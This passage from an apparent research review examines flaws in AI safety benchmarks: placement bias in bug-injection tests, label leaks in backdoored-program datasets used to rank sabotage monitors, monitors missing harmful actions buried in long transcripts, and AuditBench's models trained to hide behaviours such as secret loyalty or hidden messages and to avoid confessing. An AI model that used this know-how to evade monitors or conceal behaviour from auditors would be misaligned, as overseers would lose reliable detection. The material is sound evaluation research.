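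The remaining bugs cover every stage of a machine-learning project, and most do mild or strong damage without causing a crash. Covering every stage does not ensure that the bugs are divided among the stages in their natural shares, and success rates differ between stages. The table's last two columns pool the versions with 1, 5 and 10 bugs. The output stage is the code that formats and submits the predictions.

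| Repair agent | Projects with 1 bug fully repaired | Projects with 10 bugs fully repaired | All bugs fixed | Output-stage bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 14% | 82% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91% | 32% | 82% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64% | 0% | 43% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14% | 0% | 20% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after training | 73% | 18% | 78% | 83% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed the same share of bugs overall, but Opus fixed a larger share of those in the output stage, so a test with more bugs there would have put Opus ahead. Claude Sonnet 5's score depends even more on where the bugs are placed, since it fixed 43% of all bugs but only 19% of those in the output stage.

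Rates of full repair are low for projects with ten bugs mostly because all ten fixes have to succeed. Opus 5.5 fixed 81% of the individual bugs in those projects. If each repair were independent, it would fix all ten about 12% of the time, close to the 14% it achieved. It restored the project's score in 64% of cases, because improvements elsewhere could make up for bugs it had missed.

The last row of the table shows a small open model that Wu and colleagues trained on bugs inserted into 200 other projects. After training, it fixed output-stage bugs more often than Opus 5.5 did. In one project, the only bug added random noise to the submitted predictions. The untrained model adjusted a setting elsewhere and never opened the submission file, whereas the trained model inspected that file and removed the noise. It may have learned either a generally useful habit of checking the output code or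 where this kind of injector tends to plant bugs.

Results on other benchmarks suggest that at least part of what the model learned was general. Its success rate rose from 24% to 33% on SWE-bench Lite, which uses real problems reported in software projects. The rise on single inserted bugs was far larger, from 14% to 73%. Some of that extra gain could come from learning patterns in the injector's bugs, but the two benchmarks also differ in subject and difficulty, so we can't tell how much from this comparison.

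### Realistic bugs and rationalizing comments

To check realism, Wu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 rate how plausibly a competent engineer could introduce each bug by accident, from 1 (obvious sabotage) to 5. The initial pool averaged 3.4, and nearly half of the bugs in the versions with 1, 5 and 10 bugs got a 4 or 5. A human expert who hadn't seen the AI's ratings judged 27 of 30 randomly chosen bugs plausible in real projects. Because the sample is small, the true share could be from about 74 to 97%, and the estimate rests on one person's judgement.

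These ratings apply to individual bugs, but placement bias is a property of the whole collection. If an injector put all its bugs in the output stage, an expert could judge each one plausible, and the test would still give an inaccurate measure of how well an agent repairs natural bugs.

All ten agents that the researchers examined bug by bug were least likely to repair the bugs rated most realistic. In a stricter check of which inserted lines survived, Claude Sonnet 5 had completely removed 16% of the bugs rated 4 or 5, compared with 27 to 28% of those with lower ratings. The difference also appeared within projects that contained both higher-rated and lower-rated bugs. In projects with ten bugs, Sonnet 5 removed 12 of the 93 higher-rated bugs and 29 of the 104 others.

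The realistic bugs are typically poor modelling choices, such as discarding too much of the training data. The code itself is not wrong, and the choice hurts performance only on that particular dataset. If natural bugs resemble this group more than the rest, the benchmark's overall repair rate overstates how often natural bugs would be repaired. This is an inference from the ratings, because Claude Opus 5 judged how natural the bugs looked without comparing them with a sample of natural bugs.

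The injector often added a comment defending its change, most commonly in the text-based projects, where 46.9% of the edits had one. In the examples of obvious sabotage that Wu and colleagues print, the comments relied on invented claims about the data or a software library. Such comments could hide a bug from an agent that trusts them, or reveal the bug to an agent that has learned to suspect unusual justifications. Researchers could test which effect is stronger by deleting the comments from half the projects and comparing repair rates.

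### How the rule for keeping bugs shapes placement

An injector's free choice of place is only half of the process, because the researchers keep only the bugs that pass their check. Let gᵢ be the share of its bugs that the injector proposes in place i, and aᵢ the share of those that pass. The share of the final test in that place is then:

qᵢ = (gᵢ × aᵢ) ÷ Σ (gⱼ × aⱼ)

with the sum running over all places j. Suppose an injector proposes bugs equally often in three stages of a project, and 90%, 60% and 30% of them pass. The final test has 50% of its bugs in the first stage, 33% in the second and 17% in the third, although the injector had no preference.

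In BuggyMLE, a bug passes if it lowers the score, so the rule favours code that strongly affects the score. Bugs in logging or in the handling of rare inputs would usually fail this test, as would bugs that raise the score. Feedback after a failed attempt can strengthen this tendency by giving the injector a reason to move to more sensitive code. Wu and colleagues also chose the training projects partly because their scores respond to changes in the code.

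The rule also keeps bugs that ruin the final predictions but leave the project's own validation score intact. One such bug, an error in numbering the labels, left a validation score of 0.953 while the real test score fell to 0.017. Every agent repaired these silent bugs less often than the visible ones. But the rule counts a bug as a decoy if it inflates the validation score without changing the final predictions, even though such a bug would matter to someone who relied on that score to judge a piece of research.

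It isn't clear how much the rule shifted bug placement in BuggyMLE. One step, filtering out edits with no material effect, removed 27% of the initial pool, so it can't have changed any stage's share by more than 27 percentage points. That limit doesn't cover the earlier check on each set of changes, the retries, or the later removal of working bugs to make the easier versions.

The rule probably also makes the remaining bugs easier to repair. Each repair agent is told the clean project's score and can rerun the code as it works. In a project with ten bugs, the trained model took a score below that target as a sign that bugs remained, and kept looking until it had fixed them all. An engineer who inherits a project with natural bugs usually has no such target.

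The same formula describes the older tests. For LAVA, aᵢ is zero wherever the sample input doesn't reach, so the bugs end up close to code that fuzzers cover easily. OpenAI's rule for contractors instead favoured bugs that a critic model sometimes missed, which would tend to lower the scores of critics with the same weaknesses.

Separating an injector's habits from the effect of the rule would take two comparisons. The first would compare the locations of all proposed bugs with the locations of those that pass. The second would compare the bugs that pass with natural bugs from similar projects. Wu and colleagues mention a possible source of natural bugs, a collection of real machine-learning bugs called Defect4ML, but it too contains only bugs that somebody noticed.

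## Backdoored programs used to rank sabotage monitors

Researchers in AI control study how to use a capable model safely even if it tries to cause harm. Their main safeguard is trusted monitoring, in which a weaker, trusted model scores each of the stronger model's outputs and people audit the highest-scoring ones. Researchers choose a monitor by ranking candidates on fixed collections of honest and backdoored programs. Debsarkar and Nahata found that on one standard collection, a classifier that only counts words outranks most monitors.

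### Human code against model code

The collection uses problems from programming contests. Human contestants wrote the honest solutions, and eight language models from early 2025 or before, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote most of the backdoored ones. The standard version has 1,209 training problems, each with an honest and a backdoored program, and 1,375 test problems with one program each.

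*Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) scored 24 monitors on the test problems, which include 172 backdoored programs and 1,203 honest ones. Jha first removed all comments from the code, because comments in the backdoored programs often named the backdoor.

Debsarkar and Nahata compared those monitors with two simple classifiers. The word-count classifier counts how often each word and pair of words appears in a program, and learns from the training problems which ones are associated with a backdoor. The no-code classifier, described in the first section, uses only three facts about the problem, including its number of tests.

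| Method | AUROC | Monitors outranked |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts, comments kept | 0.891 | 22 of 24 |
| Word counts, comments removed | 0.806 | 20 of 24 |
| Three facts about the problem | 0.766 | 20 of 24 |
| Median monitor | 0.610 | – |
| Length of the code | 0.473 | – |

Luck doesn't explain the word-count result. When Debsarkar and Nahata shuffled the labels 1,000 times and repeated the procedure, 95% of the scores were at or below 0.541. But the comparison favours the word-count classifier, which learned from more than a thousand labelled pairs, while the monitors had only a written instruction. The four monitors that beat it are among the larger ones, each with at least 24 billion parameters.

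The words that the classifier counts toward "honest" are idioms of human contest programmers, and those it counts toward "backdoored" are common logical terms. The logical terms might partly reflect the backdoors themselves, so Debsarkar and Nahata compared pairs of programs for the same problem. The classifier gave the backdoored program the higher score in 93.5% of pairs when the backdoor worked, and in 87.9% when it never triggered. It can therefore distinguish the programs without a working backdoor, although a failed attempt could still leave unusual code behind.

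### Why the problem predicts the label

The no-code classifier succeeds because of how the test set's designers chose the labels. They had a backdoored program for 892 of the test problems, but 720 of the backdoors didn't work, so for those problems they used the human solution as an honest example. A problem is in the backdoored class only if an attack on it succeeded. A working backdoor has to pass all of the problem's public tests, which is easier when there are fewer of them. Problems in the backdoored class have 21 tests on average, and those in the honest class have 39. As in BuggyMLE, the rule for keeping backdoors affects where they end up, but here each location is a whole problem.

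A classifier can use this leak only if it learns the correct direction of the correlation. The score of 0.766 comes from cross-validation, which fits the classifier on part of the test set and scores it on the rest. When Debsarkar and Nahata fitted it on problems outside the test set, it scored 0.298, well below chance. Many of the honest examples in those problems had only two or three tests, so the classifier learned the opposite rule. After they limited the training problems to those with at least four tests, as in the test set, it scored 0.629 and outranked 14 monitors. That score is probably a better estimate than 0.766 of what someone without access to the test labels could achieve.

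Some of this pattern might hold in real use, because a model trying to sabotage its work could also find lightly tested code easier to attack. A monitor would then be right to be more suspicious of such code. But the strength of the pattern here depends on how often a few older models succeeded and on the decision to turn their failures into honest examples.

### Swapping the authors

If the word-count classifier mainly recognises authors, it should do worse when one author writes both kinds of program. Debsarkar and Nahata tested this in four steps:

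1. They selected 1,444 problems that had a correct human solution and a backdoored program marked as working.
2. They had Claude Sonnet 5 write an honest solution to each problem and, in a separate request, a backdoored one.
3. They kept the 99 problems for which it produced a correct honest solution and, within 13 tries, a working backdoor.
4. They refitted the classifier on each combination of honest and backdoored programs for those problems.

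The classifier's AUROC for each combination was:

| | Older models' backdoors | Sonnet 5's backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Honest code by people | 0.789 | 0.953 |
| Honest code by Sonnet 5 | 0.905 | 0.749 |

The score is lowest when Sonnet 5 wrote both the backdoored and the clean programs. The same Sonnet 5 backdoors are easiest to pick out when the clean programs are human-written and hardest when Sonnet 5 wrote them. If the classifier detected only the backdoors, its score wouldn't change this much. The same pattern appeared in a larger set of 623 problems that included failed backdoors, and when Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Sonnet 5.

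Debsarkar and Nahata also calculated how much of the classifier's advantage over guessing survives when one model writes both classes:

surviving share = (rebuilt AUROC − 0.5) ÷ (original AUROC − 0.5)

For the 99 problems, this is 0.249 ÷ 0.289, or 86%. The table compares it with the larger sets, which have one backdoor attempt per problem, whether or not the attempt worked. In the rows marked "matched request", the researchers asked for the honest program with the same wording they used for the backdoored one, but without the part about a flaw.

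| Author of both classes | Problems | Working backdoors | Original AUROC | Rebuilt AUROC | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, working backdoors only | 99 | 99 | 0.789 | 0.749 | 86% |
| Same, matched request | 96 | 96 | 0.791 | 0.693 | 66% |
| Sonnet 5, all attempts | 623 | 14 | 0.865 | 0.750 | 69% |
| Same, matched request | 586 | 13 | 0.861 | 0.641 | 39% |
| Haiku 4.5, all attempts | 611 | 2 | 0.856 | 0.534 | 10% |

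Using a single author therefore removed much less of the leak than one might expect, at least with Sonnet 5. Part of the remaining leak came from the wording of the requests. When asked for a backdoor, Sonnet 5 tended to lay out the whole program differently. It put the code in a main function in 67% of its backdoored programs and 38.5% of its honest ones. Matching the requests reduced the share of the leak that remained in both sets. Haiku 4.5 never used that layout, and the classifier could barely tell its backdoored programs from its honest ones.

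The 86% figure is uncertain (interval 66 to 109%) and doesn't show that working backdoors are easier to recognise from word counts. On the 64 problems in both Sonnet 5 sets, the surviving share was 82% with the sampled attempts and 75% with the working backdoors. On the 99 problems, replacing the working backdoors with failed attempts only lowered the rebuilt AUROC from 0.751 to 0.745. The classifier's remaining signal seems to come mostly from the problems and from the request to plant a flaw.

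Similar leaks occur in tests of AI agents. In four of the five agent datasets that Debsarkar and Nahata examined, text length alone helped separate honest from sabotaged work (AUROC up to 0.802), even though the same three models had produced both. *Releasing benign trajectories for MonitoringBench* describes a cruder leak in records of agents running computer commands. All 12,422 attack steps stored the command in a field called "cmd", while all 9,718 benign steps used "command", so a monitor could have separated the two perfectly by checking the field's name.

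### Whether monitors use the leaks

Debsarkar and Nahata point out that a high score for a simple classifier shows someone could predict the labels without finding a backdoor, but doesn't show that any monitor predicts them that way.

Their own monitor probably didn't. They had Sonnet 5 rate how suspicious programs for the 99 problems looked, and again varied who wrote the code. With the older models' backdoors, replacing human honest code with Sonnet 5's raised the monitor's AUROC only from 0.944 to 0.966, a change small enough to be noise from rescoring. With human honest code, replacing the older models' backdoors with Sonnet 5's lowered it from 0.944 to 0.755. The monitor therefore responded far more to the backdoors than to who wrote the honest code. On the pairs that Sonnet 5 wrote, the monitor's judgements were also almost unrelated to the word-count classifier's.

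This evidence covers two monitors, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, neither of which had trained on the dataset. Training a monitor on these pairs would favor the shortcuts, because they raise its score. An automated search for better monitor instructions would also favor them if it used the benchmark score to decide which version to keep.

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) reports a case in which monitors did exploit a designer's habit. The test measured whether monitors notice when an assistant answers one customer with another customer's data. It covered 40 kinds of record. For each kind, the first version had a handwritten pair of values, one belonging to the customer and one to another customer. In 25 of the 28 pairs with a natural order, the other customer's value was larger or later. A monitor could therefore beat chance by treating large values as leaks, without considering what the record was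 about.

Two leading AI models had checked all 40 pairs and approved every one. A simple statistical test revealed the pattern, which would arise by chance about 3 times in 100,000. Xu then replaced the pairs with random draws from sets of interchangeable values and used a coin toss to decide which value belonged to the customer. Monitors that could compare the values against the customer's true record were right 90% of the time in the first version but 68.2% in the corrected one, because many had been relying on the size of the value instead of the record.

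This resembles the exam-key experiments, since a person's unnoticed habit in choosing values let others guess the answer. But a monitor had to see the value to use the habit, so this isn't a prior-only baseline.

### Backdoors that don't work

A test also gives a misleading score when some of its planted defects aren't real defects. In these datasets, a backdoor counts as working if the program's answer on the trigger input differs from an honest solution's. But contest problems limit the inputs a program has to handle. If a problem statement guarantees that M will never be larger than N, any output is acceptable when M is larger, so a different answer on such an input doesn't prove the program is defective.

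Debsarkar and Nahata checked whether each trigger was a legal input and whether the program's answer differed from that of most human solutions. If a backdoor failed either check, they tried up to 40 similar legal inputs to see whether the program was wrong on any of them. Of the 172 backdoored programs in the standard test set, 141 had real backdoors. Another 17 had only an illegal trigger, 7 gave a wrong answer on a public test, and the checks were inconclusive for the remaining 7.

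If a harmless program is labeled "backdoored", the test counts a monitor's correct low score as a miss. Removing the 24 invalid programs changed the monitors' scores by a median of only 0.010. The effect was much larger in a comparison of two attackers, because one had many more invalid backdoors. On the 99 problems, the checks removed 14 of the older models' backdoors and 40 of Sonnet 5's. The researchers hadn't told Sonnet 5 that its triggers had to be legal.

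| Share of backdoors caught by the Sonnet 5 monitor | Older models' | Sonnet 5's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 problems, before the checks | 77% | 37% | 0.40 |
| 54 problems where both backdoors are real | 78% | 61% | 0.17 |

Both rows use a threshold at which the monitor flags 2% of honest human programs. Before the checks, Sonnet 5 looked like a far better attacker, but invalid backdoors could explain most of that apparent advantage. The monitor caught 37% of its 99 programs, or about 37. If none of those were among the 40 invalid ones, the monitor caught 37 of the 59 valid ones, or 63%, almost the same as the figure after the checks.

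The remaining difference of 0.17 is barely distinguishable from zero, with an interval from 0.0002 to 0.32. It also depends on the threshold, which is set by the two most suspicious-looking human programs out of 99. If the monitor is allowed to flag 5% of honest programs, the difference falls to 0.08. Part of the drop from 0.40 to 0.17 comes from using fewer problems.

MonitoringBench also had an AI model screen its benign records for mistakes that look like sabotage. "Benign" means only that nobody gave the agent a harmful side task, and an incompetent agent can still make such mistakes. A monitor that flagged one would lose credit for a reasonable judgement.

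### Authorship is not location

Marks of authorship help a monitor decide which programs contain a planted flaw, but not where in the program to look. Debsarkar and Nahata studied only the first problem, so their results don't show whether the backdoors tend to sit in predictable parts of the code.

A designer can fix either problem without fixing the other. If one model writes both the honest and the backdoored programs from matching requests, most marks of authorship should disappear, but the model may still put every flaw near the end of the program. If the designer chooses positions at random but compares human code with model code, the positions are unpredictable, but style still distinguishes the two classes. The tests also differ. Swapping the author of the honest programs reveals marks of authorship, while moving the same flaw to different positions, as Sovrano and colleagues did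 in code files, shows how much location matters.

The selection leak is closer to placement bias. It concentrates backdoors in certain problems, so a monitor with limited time could gain by inspecting lightly tested programs first. Rewriting every program in the same style wouldn't remove that advantage.

### Position in long transcripts

The contest programs are short, but monitors of AI agents often review transcripts of hours of work. In transcripts that long, the position of a harmful action can affect whether a monitor notices it.

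In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger put 800,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of harmless activity before transcripts in which a coding agent does something subtly dangerous. With this added activity, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed the dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often as they did without it. For example, a monitor that missed 2% of dangerous actions in short transcripts would miss 4% to 60% in long ones.

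They also inserted obviously harmful actions at different points in long transcripts, and the models most often missed those in the middle. In a related test of the subtler actions, adding 500,000 harmless tokens before the transcript and 100,000 after it reduced detection to 5% for a model without extended reasoning. The detection rate for Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning fell much less.

Moving the same action through the transcript is a better test of placement bias than comparing different actions that occur early or late. *StepShield* (2026) compared different actions, grouping transcripts by when an agent first departed from its task. An AI judge scored 0.68 for timely detection when the departure came in the first quarter of the transcript, 0.59 in the middle half and 0.49 in the last quarter. The other two detectors also did worse on late departures, so these may have been harder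 to recognise. Three security engineers who reviewed 100 of the transcripts reached a combined 0.92 on the same measure, which suggests that the AI judge missed evidence that was there.

The same difficulty affects results from Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. Their monitor uses a model's internal activations to detect help with cyberattacks. Both this monitor and the AI models they tested for comparison became less accurate as more text came before the harmful passage. They don't attribute this to length alone, because the content also differed and only 29 transcripts had at least 128,000 tokens before the passage. By contrast, *Using chunked monitoring to detect deception* found that monitors recognised one kind of behaviour, refusing to do a task, more often in longer transcripts.

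Long transcripts can also cause false alarms. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted harmful payments at the beginning, middle and end of agent transcripts, but reported results by transcript length. Beyond 50,000 tokens, a standard monitor based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave harmless and harmful transcripts nearly the same average suspicion score. An evaluation that counted only the planted payments the monitor flagged would miss this problem.

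*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six leading models on failed agent runs. Finding the step that caused the failure became harder as runs got longer, but length did not have the same effect on detecting that a run had failed. A planted-defect test that asks an auditor to name the faulty step may therefore be more sensitive to placement than one that asks only for a suspicion score.

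The hardest position varies. Martin and Roger found that models did worst in the middle of transcripts, while Sovrano and colleagues found that models did worst near the end of code files. Xu tested seven monitors on conversations of 2 to 64 turns, giving them a second run for comparison and a rule for making the comparison. Two lost up to 39 points of accuracy as the conversations grew longer, while the other five stayed level or improved.

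Coding agents' transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, but according to *Classifier Context Rot*, earlier monitoring benchmarks rarely had any longer than 100,000. These benchmarks therefore include almost no planted actions that come after a very long stretch of work, where detection is difficult. Their scores provide little evidence of how well monitors detect such actions, even if the planted actions are evenly spread within each short transcript.

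Martin and Roger tried two ways to make monitors less dependent on position. Reminders after each of the agent's actions helped with obvious attacks but not with subtler ones. Running the monitor repeatedly as the agent worked, each time on the transcript so far, also improved detection, because the monitor could examine a harmful action soon after it happened.

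## AuditBench: which hidden behaviours designers plant and which ones auditors look for

Auditors have to choose what to ask a language model from a practically unlimited range of questions, because they can't read it from top to bottom as they could a short program. They tend to look first for faults they already associate with AI models, and designers may have the same faults in mind when they decide what to plant.

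### How the test works

AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues released in February 2026, consists of 56 models with hidden behaviours. All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model, trained to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 behaviours. The designers instilled these in two ways. Transcript distillation trains the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains it on 40,000 invented documents about researchers who notice the behaviour in PRISM-4.

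Many of these models admitted their behaviour when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues also trained them against confession, again in two ways. With supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates answers that reveal nothing. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also penalises confessions, and it produced more secretive models. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of instilling them and two ways of suppressing confession make 56 models.

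The auditing agent is based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent is told that someone has planted a specific behaviour in PRISM-4, but isn't given the list of 14. After writing 25,000 tokens, it narrows its findings to at most ten predictions. Another model counts the run as a success if any of them captures the planted behaviour, with no penalty for wrong predictions. The agent audits every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, so each set gets 64 runs per behaviour and 896 runs in total.

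### Frequent and rare, familiar and odd

The behaviours differ in how often they show and in how familiar they are as safety worries.

| When the behaviour shows | Familiar worries | Less familiar |
|---|---|---|
| In nearly every response | Flattery; Emotional Bond (encourages the user's attachment); Self Promotion | – |
| Increasingly, as a conversation goes on | – | Increasing Pep (growing cheerfulness); Defend Objects (stands up for the dignity of inanimate objects) |
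| When a certain topic or task comes up | Defer-To-Users (agrees with users' mistakes); Hardcode Test Cases (passes off special-cased code as a full solution); Reward Wireheading (writes reward functions an AI could exploit); Hallucinates Citations (invents AI safety sources); Secret Loyalty (favours Russia's interests); Anti AI Regulation | Animal Welfare (withholds information from users who might harm animals) |
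| When the model believes something specific about the user or task | – | Contextual Optimism (gives Anthropic researchers only praise); Data Poisoning (hides messages about AI welfare in synthetic data) |

The first row follows Sheshadri and colleagues, and the other rows follow the published descriptions. The split between familiar and less familiar behaviours is a judgement call. Under this split, the behaviours that appear constantly are all familiar, and those in the last row are all odd. If an auditor misses Contextual Optimism, it's hard to tell whether the behaviour appeared too rarely or the auditor never thought of it.

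Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, measured how much the frequency of the planted behaviours varies. They gave the document-trained SFT models a large set of everyday requests and had a grader mark the responses that showed the planted behaviour. The share ranged from about 0.01% for Contextual Optimism to over 80% for Flattery. An auditor sending everyday requests would usually see Flattery in the first reply or two, but would need about 10,000 replies on average to see Contextual Optimism once.

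The KTO versions showed their behaviours in everyday replies more often, sometimes in strange ways. When asked to polish a sentence about a restaurant, the Animal Welfare model also advised researching where the ingredients come from. Training had spread the behaviour to situations the designers didn't intend, so an auditor could find it without using the intended trigger.

Nobody knows how natural hidden behaviours are distributed over a table like this one. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* discusses two natural examples from open models, which are far too few to estimate a distribution. Gemma3-27b-it expresses apparent emotional distress, but only after several turns of conversation. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it can't run, and researchers needed a large automated search to find prompts that trigger this. Neither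 behaviour is among AuditBench's 14, although the second resembles one of them, inventing citations.

### Petri's scenarios as a search prior

One AuditBench tool shows how wrong expectations can affect an audit. It uses Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, which expands short scenarios called seeds into full conversations with the model under audit. Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri's 106 default seeds three times on each model, kept the 50 conversations that a judge model rated most concerning or bizarre, and let the investigator read summaries of them.

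The investigator's success rate fell from 35.5% with ordinary chat access to 30.9% with this extra evidence, or about 41 fewer successes in 896 runs. The effect varied greatly between behaviours. The investigator identified Defer-To-Users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and 17 without, but it identified Animal Welfare in 37 with Petri and 60 without.

The gain on one behaviour and the loss on the other nearly cancel, so the overall decline comes from the remaining twelve behaviours. But these two alone show how much a comparison of tools can depend on which behaviours the designers plant. The last two rows of the table apply the measured rates to hypothetical tests.

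| Planted behaviours | Chat only | With Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Defer-To-Users | 27% | 64% |
| Animal Welfare | 94% | 58% |
| Two Defer-To-Users models for each Animal Welfare model | 49% | 62% |
| Two Animal Welfare models for each Defer-To-Users model | 71% | 60% |

Petri looks clearly useful in the third row and harmful in the fourth, although the auditor's abilities are the same in both.

Sheshadri and colleagues attribute the decline to Petri's default seeds, which cover a fairly narrow set of situations, mostly high-stakes opportunities for sabotage, and which Petri's makers didn't design to cover every behaviour that might cause concern. The seeds reflect a view of what a dangerous model does, and AuditBench's designers mostly planted other behaviours.

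The second reason is that the summaries displaced the investigator's own search. When the investigator read them, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did in chat-only runs. In half of the runs with summaries, it used its questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised in chat-only runs.

Investigators can also misread good evidence because of what they expect to find. Petri's summaries of the Increasing Pep models directly described the escalating enthusiasm, but investigators mistook it for sycophancy, a better-known fault, and missed the planted behaviour.

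### The best tools and the cases they solved

Three tools did much better than ordinary chat. Text completion makes the model continue raw text, user sampling makes it write the user's next message, and prefilling lets the auditor write the start of the model's reply. In the "scaffolded" versions, a helper model writes up to 100 varied inputs at once and returns all the results.

| Tool | Success rate |
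|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Petri's default seeds | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Without the helper, the first three tools scored 34.5 to 35.0%, no better than chat. The investigator seldom used them well by itself, and it never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Honesty steering alters the model's internal activations to make it more candid. The steered models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, which drew attention away from the planted behaviour.

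The best score, 58.0% overall for scaffolded text completion, depends heavily on how the designers planted the behaviours. The tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with SFT and 82.6% with KTO, so it must have averaged about 31% on transcript-trained models. If the designers had used only transcripts, its score would have looked unremarkable. It may do better on document-trained models because a model that learned its behaviour from documents may reveal it when asked to continue one.

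Contextual Optimism shows a similar match. The chat-only investigator rarely found it, and none of the tools that examine a model's internals helped. With scaffolded user sampling, the investigator found it in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained SFT model and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one. When the models wrote the user's side of a conversation, they produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies and noticed the favouritism.

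Sheshadri and colleagues explain that the model was revealing its training data, in which such users appear. The trigger leaked because the designers had to demonstrate it thousands of times in training. A natural bias with an equally narrow trigger might not have such a concentration of examples in the training data, and user sampling would then help less.

The investigator could recognise the Anti AI Regulation behaviour once something pointed it to the subject, but it had difficulty thinking of the subject on its own. On the document-trained SFT model, the chat-only investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. It found the behaviour in 8 runs when it also had a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features with readable labels. Some of those labels concerned AI governance and regulation, so the investigator questioned the model about AI policy until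 the model showed its bias. The investigator found the behaviour in 14 runs with activation oracles, which describe internal activity in ordinary language, and in 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or text completion.

Two details of the design may have favoured the scaffolded tools. The helper model's instructions describe the planted behaviour as not harmful or toxic but related to general worries about AI safety and alignment. The investigator's own instructions don't include this hint. The designers also tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, covering six of the behaviours, and those models count toward the final scores. Sheshadri and colleagues don't isolate the effect of either detail, and the hint is too vague to explain by itself how the investigator found something as specific as favouritism toward Anthropic.

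### What a guesser would score

Ten predictions are a lot when there are only 14 behaviours. A guesser who knows the published list and picks ten at random will be right 71% of the time (10 in 14) without sending the model any messages, while the best tool scored 58%.

Sheshadri and colleagues don't make this comparison, and it would be unfair to their investigator, which never saw the list. But for an auditor that has seen the list, the prior-only baseline is 71%. The list is public, so later models may learn it in training. Prasanna and colleagues note that their auditor's knowledge cutoff predates AuditBench's release.

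The baseline depends directly on the number of predictions:

| Predictions allowed | Score of a guesser who knows the list |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 5 | 36% |
| 10 | 71% |

A guesser without the list of behaviours would do worse, but nobody knows by how much. The many checks in AuditBench's appendices don't appear to include a guess-only baseline, in which an agent makes ten predictions without access to the model. The chat-only score of 35.5% is about what a fixed set of ten predictions would earn if it included five of the 14 behaviours. Running the same investigator on an unmodified Llama model and grading its predictions against all 14 behaviours would show how close it comes to 35.5% when there is no planted behaviour to find.

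The published results limit how much of the investigator's success guessing can explain. A guesser who never examines the model would do equally well whatever the training method. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained SFT models but 22.2% on transcript-trained KTO models. Blind guessing can therefore account for a success rate of about 22% at most, unless evidence from the easier models led the investigator to discard correct guesses. It can account for almost none of the successes on Contextual Optimism, which the chat-only investigator hardly ever named.

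Guessing may matter more for behaviours that match a common idea of what an AI would hide. Prasanna and colleagues asked AuditBench's confession questions of an unmodified Llama model, which had no planted behaviour, with instructions not to deny having a goal. Of its answers, 9% counted as confessions to Emotional Bond and 6.5% as confessions to Self Promotion. The model often invented a goal of maximising user engagement or promoting its fictional developer.

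They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read 50 of the unmodified model's answers and describe its hidden behaviour, if it had one. In only 8% of trials, the auditor concluded that the model had no hidden behaviour. It typically reported the invented engagement goal. When the model's instructions didn't forbid a denial, the auditor concluded that there was no hidden behaviour in about 50% of trials. An auditor that reported a hidden wish for engagement in every model would sometimes be partly right on AuditBench, though the benchmark's grading requires a specific behaviour and might reject such a vague answer.

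The baseline also depends on what evaluators tell the auditor. *Distill to Detect* (2026) used Petri and the AuditBench investigator to search for planted preferences, such as a fondness for owls or Fanta. Both auditors were told to look for a preference, but not which one. Although this hint rules out most kinds of behaviour, it would help a guesser little, because a very large number of preferences remain possible and the grader accepted only the exact one.

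### Whether the planted behaviours are really there

Planted behaviours, like planted backdoors, may not work. To check, Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI judge score each model in 50 situations designed to bring out its behaviour. All the models showed their behaviour more strongly than unmodified Llama did, but that is easy to do when Llama seldom shows the behaviour.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* reports a stricter check, with criteria that the researchers registered in advance. They tested AuditBench models built on the smaller Qwen3-14B, using the transcript-trained KTO versions of every behaviour except Increasing Pep. To pass, a model had to meet two conditions:

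1. It shows the behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts that should trigger it.
2. Its rate exceeds that of unmodified Qwen3-14B by more than 20 percentage points, even at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval.

Seven of the 13 passed: Anti AI Regulation, Animal Welfare, Contextual Optimism, Hallucinates Citations, Emotional Bond, Defend Objects and Hardcode Test Cases. Data Poisoning, Defer-To-Users, Flattery, Reward Wireheading, Secret Loyalty and Self Promotion failed.

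The result doesn't apply directly to AuditBench's main scores, which come from the larger Llama models and all four kinds of training. A failure may also mean that the training instilled the behaviour too weakly, in which case even a good auditor will miss it. It may instead mean that the unmodified model already behaves that way, which is plausible for flattery and for agreeing with users. An auditor could then name the behaviour correctly for almost any model, whether or not the behaviour was planted, and the score would overstate the auditor's skill.

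Removing the failures would make the remaining test cleaner but easier to guess. With seven behaviours and ten predictions, a guesser who knew the list would score 100% by naming every behaviour on it.

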